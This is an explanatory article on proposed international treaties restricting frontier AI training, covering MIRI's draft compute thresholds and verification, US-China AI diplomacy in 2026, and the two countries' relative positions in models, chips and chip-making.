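# Unequal capabilities and verification in treaties restricting frontier AI training

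## What would a treaty on frontier AI training restrict?

A treaty on frontier AI training would commit states to limiting the building of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Frontier training means training such models at or near the largest scale in use at the time. Researchers and campaigners have published several drafts, which differ over what to limit: how long work must stop, how much computation a training run may use, or how many specialised chips anyone may gather in one place. No treaty restricting AI training exists, and as of early December 2026 no governments are negotiating one.

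In November 2025, the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, published a detailed draft treaty. Its purpose is to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. National law would not be enough, because rivals in other countries would continue. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

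### How developers train a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that a computer uses to predict what comes next in a piece of text. The weights start out random. In pre-training, the computer predicts each token (a short fragment of text) in a passage from the tokens before it. It measures the error, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce it, and adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens.

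In the next stage, post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers and have people rate its replies. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems many times and the computer adjusts its weights to favour whatever led to correct solutions.

The usual unit of training computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. A common rule of thumb is that pre-training takes six FLOP per weight for each token, about two to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct the weights. A model with 100 billion weights that learns from 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

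Inference is running a finished model to produce answers or actions. The weights stay fixed, so the only computation needed is for prediction, which takes about two FLOP per weight per token. An answer of 1,000 tokens from the same model takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP, and six billion such answers take as much computation as the whole training run. A service that gives 200 million answers a day uses that much in a month. The same chips can do both jobs, so a large data centre full of busy chips does not prove that anyone is training a model. Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from inference, since much of it consists of the model generating answers.

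### Why the drafts count computation

A treaty needs to restrict a quantity that people can know before a dangerous model exists. Developers can only measure a model's capability after training it, but they know in advance roughly how much computation a run will use, and larger runs have generally produced more capable models. Computation also leaves physical traces. Scher and colleagues base their case for verification on the fact that AI chips are expensive and specialised and that frontier development takes thousands of them.

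An AI chip is a processor built mainly for training and running AI models. It does huge numbers of multiplications at the same time, whereas an ordinary processor does a few things quickly in sequence. The Nvidia H100 has become the standard unit for counting AI chips, so inspectors can total the computing speed of a mixed stock in "H100-equivalents". Each chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacks of fast memory mounted next to the processor. Without it, the arithmetic units would sit idle much of the time because data would arrive too slowly. Factories make the most advanced processors by printing circuit patterns on silicon with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, a process called EUV lithography.

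The supply of AI chips depends on a few firms. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft points out that Nvidia designs most of the chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them on machines made only by ASML of the Netherlands. The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is another bottleneck. The drafts focus on hardware mainly because of this concentration, and because software is far easier to copy and hide.

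Computation becomes a less accurate proxy for capability over time, however. Algorithms and training data improve, so a run of a given size yields a more capable model each year. Scher and colleagues accept that models trained at their proposed limit could be much more capable by the time a treaty took effect than models of that size are now, and that nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous. A training threshold also misses the gains from letting a finished model reason for longer at inference. A fixed FLOP limit therefore permits increasingly capable models unless someone has the authority to lower it.

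### Four kinds of limit

A pause stops frontier training for a set period. Developers keep the models they have, and training resumes on a known date unless the parties agree to an extension. A pause is attractive because governments can accept it without agreeing on which capabilities are dangerous or what would make further training safe.

A ceiling on the size of training runs bans any larger run while the rule is in force. Its effect depends largely on where it is set. If the ceiling is above the largest run so far, followers can still scale up to it, and it blocks only the leader's next increase in scale. If it is below, nobody may train another model as large as today's frontier models, though whoever already has such models keeps them.

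A ban can last until stated conditions are met instead of ending on a set date. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on building superintelligence. They wanted it to last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could do the work "safely and controllably" and the public firmly backed them. Neither condition has an obvious measure, so whoever judges whether they have been met controls how long the ban lasts. If two governments must both agree to lift the ban, either can keep it in force.

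A treaty could restrict the hardware used for training. States could limit how many chips may be housed together outside inspected sites, who may buy them, or how many are made each year (a production cap). Chips are easier to count than FLOP, but these limits also affect inference, so they can burden hospitals, software firms and anyone else who only runs existing models.

### The MIRI draft

MIRI's draft combines three of these: a ceiling, a ban that lasts until superintelligence can be built safely, and limits on hardware. It also restricts research, because better algorithms would otherwise make the ceiling less effective.

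Scher and colleagues propose two thresholds for training: a Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP and a Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. No party may train a model above the Strict Threshold or allow anyone in its territory to do so. Developers need approval for training runs between the two thresholds and must work under supervision, but smaller runs are exempt from both requirements. A separate cap of 10^23 FLOP on post-training matters most for models that predate the treaty, because developers could otherwise keep improving them with reinforcement learning, using a small fraction of the compute that pre-training took.

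These numbers are low by the standards of the industry. Scher and colleagues use estimates of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and they describe both models as near the frontier but not at it. According to MIRI, by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, beginning with GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. That is 500 times the Strict Threshold. The draft's ceiling would effectively ban frontier developers from training new models at anything like their usual scale, though they could still run their existing ones.

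The hardware rule, which follows from the same numbers, requires parties to move any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to that of a well-funded university laboratory. An H100 working at 40 per cent of its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second. At that rate, 16 of them would take 18 days to reach the Monitored Threshold and five years to reach the Strict Threshold. Less precise arithmetic would shorten both times, perhaps by half. The rule lets small research groups use their clusters without monitoring, while making a forbidden run on an unmonitored cluster very slow.

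By the same arithmetic, someone could reach the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in three months with only about 300 H100s, worth about $10 million at the 2025 price. A run the size of Grok 4's would take about 160,000 in the same time. It is much easier to notice 160,000 missing chips than 300, so a low ceiling adds a margin of safety but makes violations harder to find.

A developer seeking approval for a run between the thresholds must report its code, data and expected number of FLOP to the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's expert agency, and let agency staff examine the data under supervision. American and Chinese inspectors on site must both agree before the run starts. The agency then monitors the run, can request the model's data at chosen points, and can halt it if the findings are alarming. The agency may also authorise specialised training, for example for medical purposes.

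An Executive Council oversees the agency, and its only initial members are the United States and China. Other states can join the treaty, and the Council may admit further members, but Scher and colleagues deliberately keep it small so that it can act quickly. The Council sets budgets and policy, appoints the agency's Director-General and approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of a site that another party suspects. It decides by unanimity, and each member can veto the agency's decisions. The agency may update definitions such as the FLOP thresholds as technology changes. In an emergency, the Director-General can change key thresholds alone for up to thirty days, after which the change needs the Council's approval.

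On paper, this structure solves the problem of loosening thresholds, since someone can lower them. It also gives Washington and Beijing equal power over every important decision, whatever the gap between their industries, because neither can be outvoted. Read literally, the unanimity rule would also let either country block an inspection of itself. To guard against this, the draft preserves both countries' right to use their own intelligence services to check compliance.

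Research is harder to quantify. Parties would restrict work on more efficient AI chips, on training spread over many separate sites, and on methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation would remain unrestricted. The draft also has rules on chip production and withdrawal from the treaty.

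### How the other proposals compare

Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in March 2025. It also has a compute threshold, but crossing it triggers mandatory audits instead of a prohibition. The audits would cover the model, the developer's information security and its management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could order a pause if it judged the risk unacceptable. A leader whose models pass could keep advancing. The treaty's effectiveness therefore depends on the quality of the audits, which is not true of MIRI's flat prohibition.

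A simpler 2023 draft for a global compute cap would make training above an agreed number of FLOP illegal everywhere. The "pacing" proposals of July to September 2026 are not treaties. In the one that drew the most attention, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for outside evaluators in the laboratories, coordination among companies on the speed of progress, and cooperation between states.

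| Proposal | What it restricts | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, November 2025 | Training above 10^24 FLOP; post-training above 10^23; chip clusters outside monitored sites; some research | Ceiling, conditional ban and hardware limit |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty, March 2025 | Training above a compute threshold, where auditors find the risk unacceptable | Supervision, with power to order a pause |
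| Global compute cap, 2023 | All training above an agreed number of FLOP | Ceiling |
| "Pacing" proposals, July to September 2026 | The speed of frontier development | Voluntary slowdown without a fixed number |

### Where diplomacy stands

American and Chinese officials do discuss AI, but so far not limits on training. Caixin's *中美经贸磋商在纽约举行 并就人工智能问题举行对话* (2026) reports that a first dialogue took place in New York on 20 September 2026, alongside trade talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the American. Later that week President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington, where the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold another dialogue in November. The White House announcement gave no starting date for the channel. As the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά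 ΤΝ* (2026) points out, the announcement also didn't specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

President Trump ruled out a slowdown as the summit closed, telling reporters that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He put the American lead at a year or more and said that China wanted to stop American progress because of it. This is a leading country's objection to any training limit, since it believes it has more to lose than the countries behind it.

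Bessent described the agenda for the next round on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and would have a direct line for warning each other of serious incidents. His list included neither a pause nor a compute threshold.

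Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The commitment does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The commitment concerns the use of AI systems, so a state could honour it fully while training models of any size.

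The signals from Shenzhen on regulation conflict. Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the state agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump told the summit that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation". But according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, he also said that both leaders want regulations. Trump's two remarks are consistent if he meant that each country should regulate itself, which would rule out a treaty like MIRI's. In Congress, by contrast, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

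The United States is meanwhile restricting China's access to hardware on its own. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened controls on advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. These export controls use the same bottlenecks as a treaty would, but they are meant to preserve an American lead and do not bind American developers.

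The next AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. In early December it was still unclear whether the dialogue had taken place, and neither government appears to have announced a result. Even the suggestions for its agenda were modest compared with the draft treaties. Three days before the planned date, Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

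MIRI's path to a treaty has two stages before negotiations on verifiable limits begin. In the first, the countries jointly promise not to use AI for acts such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each starts to track its own chips. In the second, they set up secure channels between senior officials and give each other advance notice of major training runs. The incident channel, once it works, would supply part of this second stage, but neither government has offered to announce its training runs to the other.

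At the start of December 2026, Trump and Xi were days away from their fourth meeting of the year, expected at the G20 summit in Miami. Even more conventional business between the two countries was moving slowly. Their armed forces had still not finished a memorandum on preventing accidents when the South China Morning Post looked into it in November, partly because of differing views within the American administration, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

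## How unequal are states in models, chips and chip-making?

American companies build the most capable models. Chinese companies come next and match them within months, but China has only about a seventh as much AI computing power as the United States. In 2026 its main chip designer, Huawei, will produce about a twenty-fifth as much as Nvidia, and no Chinese company sells EUV machines. China is ahead in electricity. A treaty would affect these layers separately. A ceiling on FLOP would apply to new models, a rule on clusters to existing chips, and a production cap to future chips.

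### Models

In mid-2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how far Chinese models lag American ones on hacking tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier American ones. The Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, while the American models are closed. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models of four months before. In a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

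Other estimates range from three months to a year or more. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models caught up with the best closed ones after about three months on average, using an index that combines many benchmarks. MIRI estimated around six months, and President Trump estimated a year or more.

These numbers conflict less than they seem to. AISI measures the lag by finding the older American model that a Chinese model matches. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched models from February. But in April, Anthropic and OpenAI had unveiled Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had observed. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. If open models took until the following April to do so, the lag would be a year, and both Trump's figure and AISI's would have been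 correct.

Later evidence on this is mixed. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder reports that the model beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models on offensive hacking. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, an August 2026 report from the American research firm Rhodium Group, predicts that China will have models as capable as Mythos within months.

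The choice of tasks also affects the result. AISI tested only hacking and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. Epoch's index averages over many skills, so a follower can be close overall while trailing badly on the hardest tasks. Trump named no measure. Any comparison of release dates leaves out models that companies have trained but not released.

Chinese developers may owe some of their speed to American models. Rhodium mentions allegations of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. If the allegations are true, how far Chinese models lag behind American ones depends partly on how soon American companies make their best models available.

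### Installed chips

The gap in hardware is much wider. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 17.1 million.

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China makes itself. The remaining 18 per cent or so is in other countries. These are Epoch's latest national shares, from October 2026. The estimate relies on customs records, so it reflects where chips are located, not who owns them.

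Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google alone owned about 25 per cent, and the five largest American cloud and internet companies together owned over 70 per cent.

Smuggling probably explains much of the difference, because the count by owner excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's. Adding them to the 5 per cent in the count by owner raises China's share to roughly 8 per cent. But the estimate depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch's 90 per cent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range smuggled chips would provide most of China's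 AI computing power.

An older estimate puts China higher. In May 2025, Epoch AI credited it with 15 per cent of the performance of the world's GPU clusters, with Germany, Japan and France playing marginal roles. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used Epoch's data on clusters, treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. The count by owner also omits chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The share of the world's computing power that China can use could therefore be several percentage points above 10 per cent, but no plausible correction brings it near the American share.

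A small share of the hardware is still enough for a frontier training run. If 660,000 H100-equivalents were a third of China's stock, China had about 2 million at the end of 2025. In principle, that was enough for a dozen simultaneous three-month runs the size of Grok 4's, if the chips had been in the right places and not needed for other work. This helps explain how China can be only months behind on models with a seventh of the hardware. The shortage does more to limit how many experiments its developers can try and how many users they can serve.

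China's individual sites are also smaller. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which combines satellite images with company disclosures. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. TechNode (2026) reported in September that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at another site in Inner Mongolia. Each chip is about half as fast as an H100, so the total would be close to Horinger's. DeepSeek intends to use the chips for inference and has no current plan to train on them.

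Training on Huawei's chips has proved difficult. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them and Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so a count in H100-equivalents probably overstates what China's stock of chips can do.

### Who makes the chips

American companies dominate the design of AI chips. Stanford HAI estimates that Nvidia's chips supply over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Google and Amazon designed much of the rest. Huawei's share is small but growing.

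Next, a factory prints the design onto silicon wafers to make the logic die, the part of the chip that calculates. TSMC does this for almost every leading AI chip. The process it will use for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre. SMIC, the leading Chinese manufacturer, fits 113 million with its best process in mass production. Higher density allows a chip of the same size to do more calculations, so Huawei's engineers start at a disadvantage.

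The logic die needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States produce nearly all HBM. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only starting to produce it in quantity.

Packaging then joins the logic and memory on an interposer, usually a slice of silicon with thousands of fine copper connections. TSMC dominates this step too. A larger package lets a designer put more silicon in one chip, but a single fault can ruin all the expensive parts inside. As Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* explains, two chips can need very different amounts of logic, memory and packaging, so the scarcest input differs between designers.

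The most advanced factories print circuits with ASML's EUV machines, which export controls keep out of China. SMIC uses older machines with deep-ultraviolet light, which has a longer wavelength and cannot print the finest lines in one exposure. SMIC therefore exposes a layer several times through different masks. Each extra exposure takes time and can introduce errors, which raises the cost and lowers the share of working chips.

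China is trying to build its own EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Epoch AI expects no useful Chinese EUV machines until after 2030, and thinks SMIC will be unable to get beyond roughly the 5-nanometre class before the end of the decade. Meanwhile, TSMC aims to start making 1.6-nanometre-class chips by 2028.

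### How much China can produce

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia will make 5.9 million. The Huawei estimate matches what the company expects to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. The gap in computing power is far larger because Nvidia's chips are much faster. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei will produce about 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million. Huawei's share is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output, or 6 per cent at the upper end of Epoch's uncertainty range.

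Epoch estimates 800,000 Huawei chips for 2025, almost the same as the 805,000 estimated by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis. The agreement is reassuring, but the two groups' forecasts are not independent, because Epoch bases its model of future memory supply on SemiAnalysis's figures.

Comparing two companies also leaves out other producers on both sides. In China, Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu are increasing production of their own designs. Google's chips add far more on the American side. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than twice what Huawei will make in the whole year.

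Memory is Huawei's tightest constraint. Before American controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) took effect in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks from foreign makers. Huawei used much of its reserve in 2025, and Epoch expects the rest to run out in 2026. Of this year's 1.5 million chips, only about 240,000 will use Chinese HBM. Another 430,000 will depend mostly on the stockpile, 80,000 on newly smuggled memory, and 750,000 on a slower kind of memory that China can make in volume. These last chips suit mainly the early stage of inference, when a model processes the user's prompt.

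Using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei would make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s a year by 2028. That would be around 1 per cent of Nvidia's output, which is also growing. Huawei's share would be about 3 per cent measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more than calculating speed for much of inference. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as its domestic suppliers could provide, it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's computing power.

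After 2028 the forecasts become much less certain. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Epoch calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, up to eighteen times its 2028 output. The consultancy Futurum, in *Escape Velocity*, expects China to master HBM4-class memory, the newest generation, in 2028. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which McGuire wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, is closer to Epoch and argues that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia. None of these forecasts has China overtaking the American industry this decade, but they differ over whether it will have a large independent supply of chips by 2030. That could matter more for a treaty that lasts into the 2030s.

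New AI chips will soon provide more computing power than the existing stock. Nvidia's 2026 output alone exceeds all the AI computing power that existed in May. Epoch estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. As long as China makes so few of the new chips, its share of total AI computing power will tend to fall, so a treaty signed in 2028 would start from a more unequal position than one signed now.

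### Export controls in late 2026

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and tightened the rules several times. In December 2025 Trump partly reversed course by allowing approved customers to buy Nvidia's H200, a more capable chip than China could previously buy legally. A Commerce Department rule of January 2026 replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments of a product to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Chips that passed through the United States also incurred a 25 per cent tariff. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from an American policy institute, estimated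 that the rule could permit sales of up to one million chips.

Few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China. Washington required Chinese buyers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing told its companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad, Tom's Hardware reported in the spring. In July the American official in charge of export controls told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing approved some deliveries in August. Each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

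On 17 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping these chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of them and related products there in the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, and several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which takes these figures from Reuters, attributes the restrictions to Beijing's wish to depend less on American technology.

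An H200 calculates at the same speed as an H100 and has more memory. The chips in Hong Kong therefore equal about two-thirds of Huawei's output for 2026. Beijing deliberately created part of China's shortage to protect a market for domestic chips. This complicates the common assumption that China would accept almost any treaty that brought it more hardware.

The United States is tightening its chip controls again. The rules of 16 November on chips rented abroad close the main legal way around the controls. China's Ministry of Commerce promised unspecified countermeasures, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). China has strong ones available because it dominates the supply of rare earths and magnets. SemiAnalysis cites Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that when China cut off exports of these to the United States in 2025, Washington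 had to resume Nvidia sales to China to get them back.

### Electricity and researchers

China's clearest advantage is in electricity, of which it generates more than twice as much as the United States. Rhodium describes power supply and transmission as the main constraint on new AI data centres outside China, because grids there must also meet demand from new factories, electric vehicles and heating. The United States already has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI, so its problem is powering additional ones.

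China needs some of its surplus power to make up for less efficient chips. Horinger uses 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.1 kilowatts each. Nvidia claims its new Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation. Cheap and abundant power lets Huawei connect thousands of weaker chips in one system, but it can't end the chip shortage.

Skilled researchers are harder to count. China and the United States lead in top AI researchers, according to figures from The Economist that the Japanese bank MUFG reproduces in *The AI Weekly* (2026). The ranking draws on papers at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Publications are a weak guide to frontier skill because leading companies keep many of their best methods secret. Still, the two countries are plausibly much closer in talent than in chips. A treaty could not transfer or inspect expertise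 as it could hardware, and researchers would keep their expertise during a pause.

### Four classes of state

The United States leads and China follows, but neither is self-sufficient. American companies rely on Taiwanese factories, Korean memory and Dutch machines. Rhodium judges that only China could plausibly become largely self-sufficient across the whole AI industry, but Epoch AI estimates that China is currently 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply as the United States.

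Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan form a third class. They train no frontier models, but the leader could not build more of its best chips without them. Japan is less visible than the other three because its companies mostly sell chip factories materials and equipment, including the light-sensitive coatings used in lithography.

The fourth class, which includes most countries, has neither frontier models nor an indispensable part of the supply chain. Some host large data centres, often for American companies. All can download open-weight models, so as users they are only months behind the frontier, even though they could not build such models themselves.

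| Layer | Leader: United States | Follower: China | Taiwan, Netherlands, South Korea, Japan | States with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best models | Has the most capable models | 4 to 7 months behind on hacking tasks (AISI); perhaps a year behind the newest models | No frontier models; can use open ones | No frontier models; can use open ones |
| Installed AI chips | About 72% of computing power added since 2022 | About 10%, plus chips rented abroad | Part of the remaining 18% | Part of the remaining 18% |
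| Yearly chip output | Nvidia designs: 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, mostly made in Taiwan | Huawei: about 0.9 million, partly with foreign memory | Taiwan makes and packages most leading chips; South Korea makes most HBM | Almost none |
| Chip-making equipment | Major supplier, but makes no complete EUV machines | Uses older lithography; EUV still at the prototype stage | The Netherlands makes all EUV machines; Japan supplies other equipment and materials | Almost none |
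| Electricity | Grid limits new data centres | Abundant | Mostly constrained | Varies widely |
| Skilled researchers | One of the two largest groups | One of the two largest groups | Smaller groups, with special strength in chip-making | Mostly small groups |

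## Would a limit freeze the leader's advantage or erase it?

A limit could freeze the leader's advantage or erase it, depending on its design. If a treaty held each country to its present scale of training, the United States would keep its lead. If it set one ceiling for both, China could catch up to that ceiling. If it restricted training but not chip-making, both countries could build capacity to use once the restriction ended.

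### The gap under each kind of limit

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the leader's largest training run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about as much as Grok 4's, and the follower's largest used a tenth as much, 5 × 10^25. Suppose also that, without restrictions, the largest runs in both countries grow fivefold a year. These numbers are not an estimate of the real gap.

Without a treaty, the ratio stays at ten to one, and the follower reaches each new scale about 1.4 years after the leader. If the leader stops alone, the follower catches up after t years, where 5^t = 10, so t = log 10 ÷ log 5 ≈ 1.43, or about 17 months. A year after that, the follower's largest run is five times the leader's.

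If the treaty set a common ceiling at the leader's present level, the follower would reach it in the same 17 months but would then have to stop too. If the ceiling were 10^26 FLOP, which is between the two countries' present levels, the follower would reach it in only five months, and the leader would have to go back to smaller runs.

MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is far below both countries' largest earlier training runs. The same limit would apply to both countries' new training from the first day, but each would keep the models it already had, and the leader's would have taken ten times as much computation to train. How long that advantage lasted would depend on how fast algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match the follower's old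 model after about 3.6 years and the leader's after about 5.7. But MIRI's draft also restricts research into better algorithms. The more effective that restriction was, the longer the leader's old models would stay ahead, so even MIRI's ceiling would preserve part of the American lead.

A freeze at present levels gives each country its own limit on the size of a training run. The leader may repeat runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the follower may repeat runs of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the leader's limit stays ten times the follower's while the freeze lasts.

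If a treaty pauses training but leaves chip-making unrestricted, the result depends on who adds chips faster. If the follower's stock of chips grew fivefold a year during a two-year pause, it could resume with training runs 25 times as large as before. But the leader would be adding chips too, and American companies are currently adding far more than Chinese companies are. A short pause would probably favour the United States, though one that lasted into the 2030s could favour China if its chip industry grows as fast as optimists forecast.

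| Limit | Leader's largest permitted run compared with the follower's | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 to 1 | Follower stays 1.4 years behind |
| Leader stops alone | Level after 1.4 years | Erased, then reversed |
| Common ceiling at the leader's level | Level once the follower reaches it, after 1.4 years | Erased |
| Common ceiling below both | Level at once | Erased for new models; leader keeps better old ones |
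| Freeze at present levels | 10 to 1 | Preserved |
| Pause on training, free chip-making | No runs until the pause ends | Depends on who builds more chips |

### What training compute leaves out

Better algorithms would shorten the catch-up time. If the leader trained nothing new while the follower gained fivefold from scale and threefold from algorithms, the follower's effective computation would grow fifteenfold a year, and it would catch up in about ten months instead of 17. A single discovery can matter more than the average trend. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. If only the follower made such a discovery, a tenfold gap would shrink to 1.4-fold, even with no additional chips.

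A shortage of good training data could slow the follower down. Larger runs need more text and more practice tasks, which a country may lack even if it has the chips.

Distillation makes the follower's progress depend on the leader's. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American developers would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. Distillation can bring a follower close to the leader's latest model but helps much less in going beyond it. If the US paused, China might therefore catch up quickly but not pull ahead at the same speed.

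Countries with equal models could still have unequal power. A country with seven times as much computing power can run about seven times as many copies of the same model, or let each copy reason for longer. A ceiling on training would not reduce this American advantage in inference, which would become more valuable as models took over more research and military work.

### Why Washington might refuse

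President Trump raised this objection in September, saying that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*). The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, gives a fuller reason, describing the technology race as a contest between two countries that want different world orders, with AI as a means of gaining and using the power to shape them. On this view, parity with China would be a loss for the United States even if the treaty worked perfectly.

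The case becomes stronger if the treaty might fail. Under a common ceiling, the leader gives up an advantage it already has in exchange for the follower giving up growth it only hopes for. If China then secretly trained a larger model, it might only narrow the gap if the United States were still a year ahead, but from an equal start the secret run would put China in front. The lead also would not come back if the treaty collapsed. A lead therefore protects the United States if the treaty fails, and a common ceiling removes that protection just when the United States starts to depend on China's compliance.

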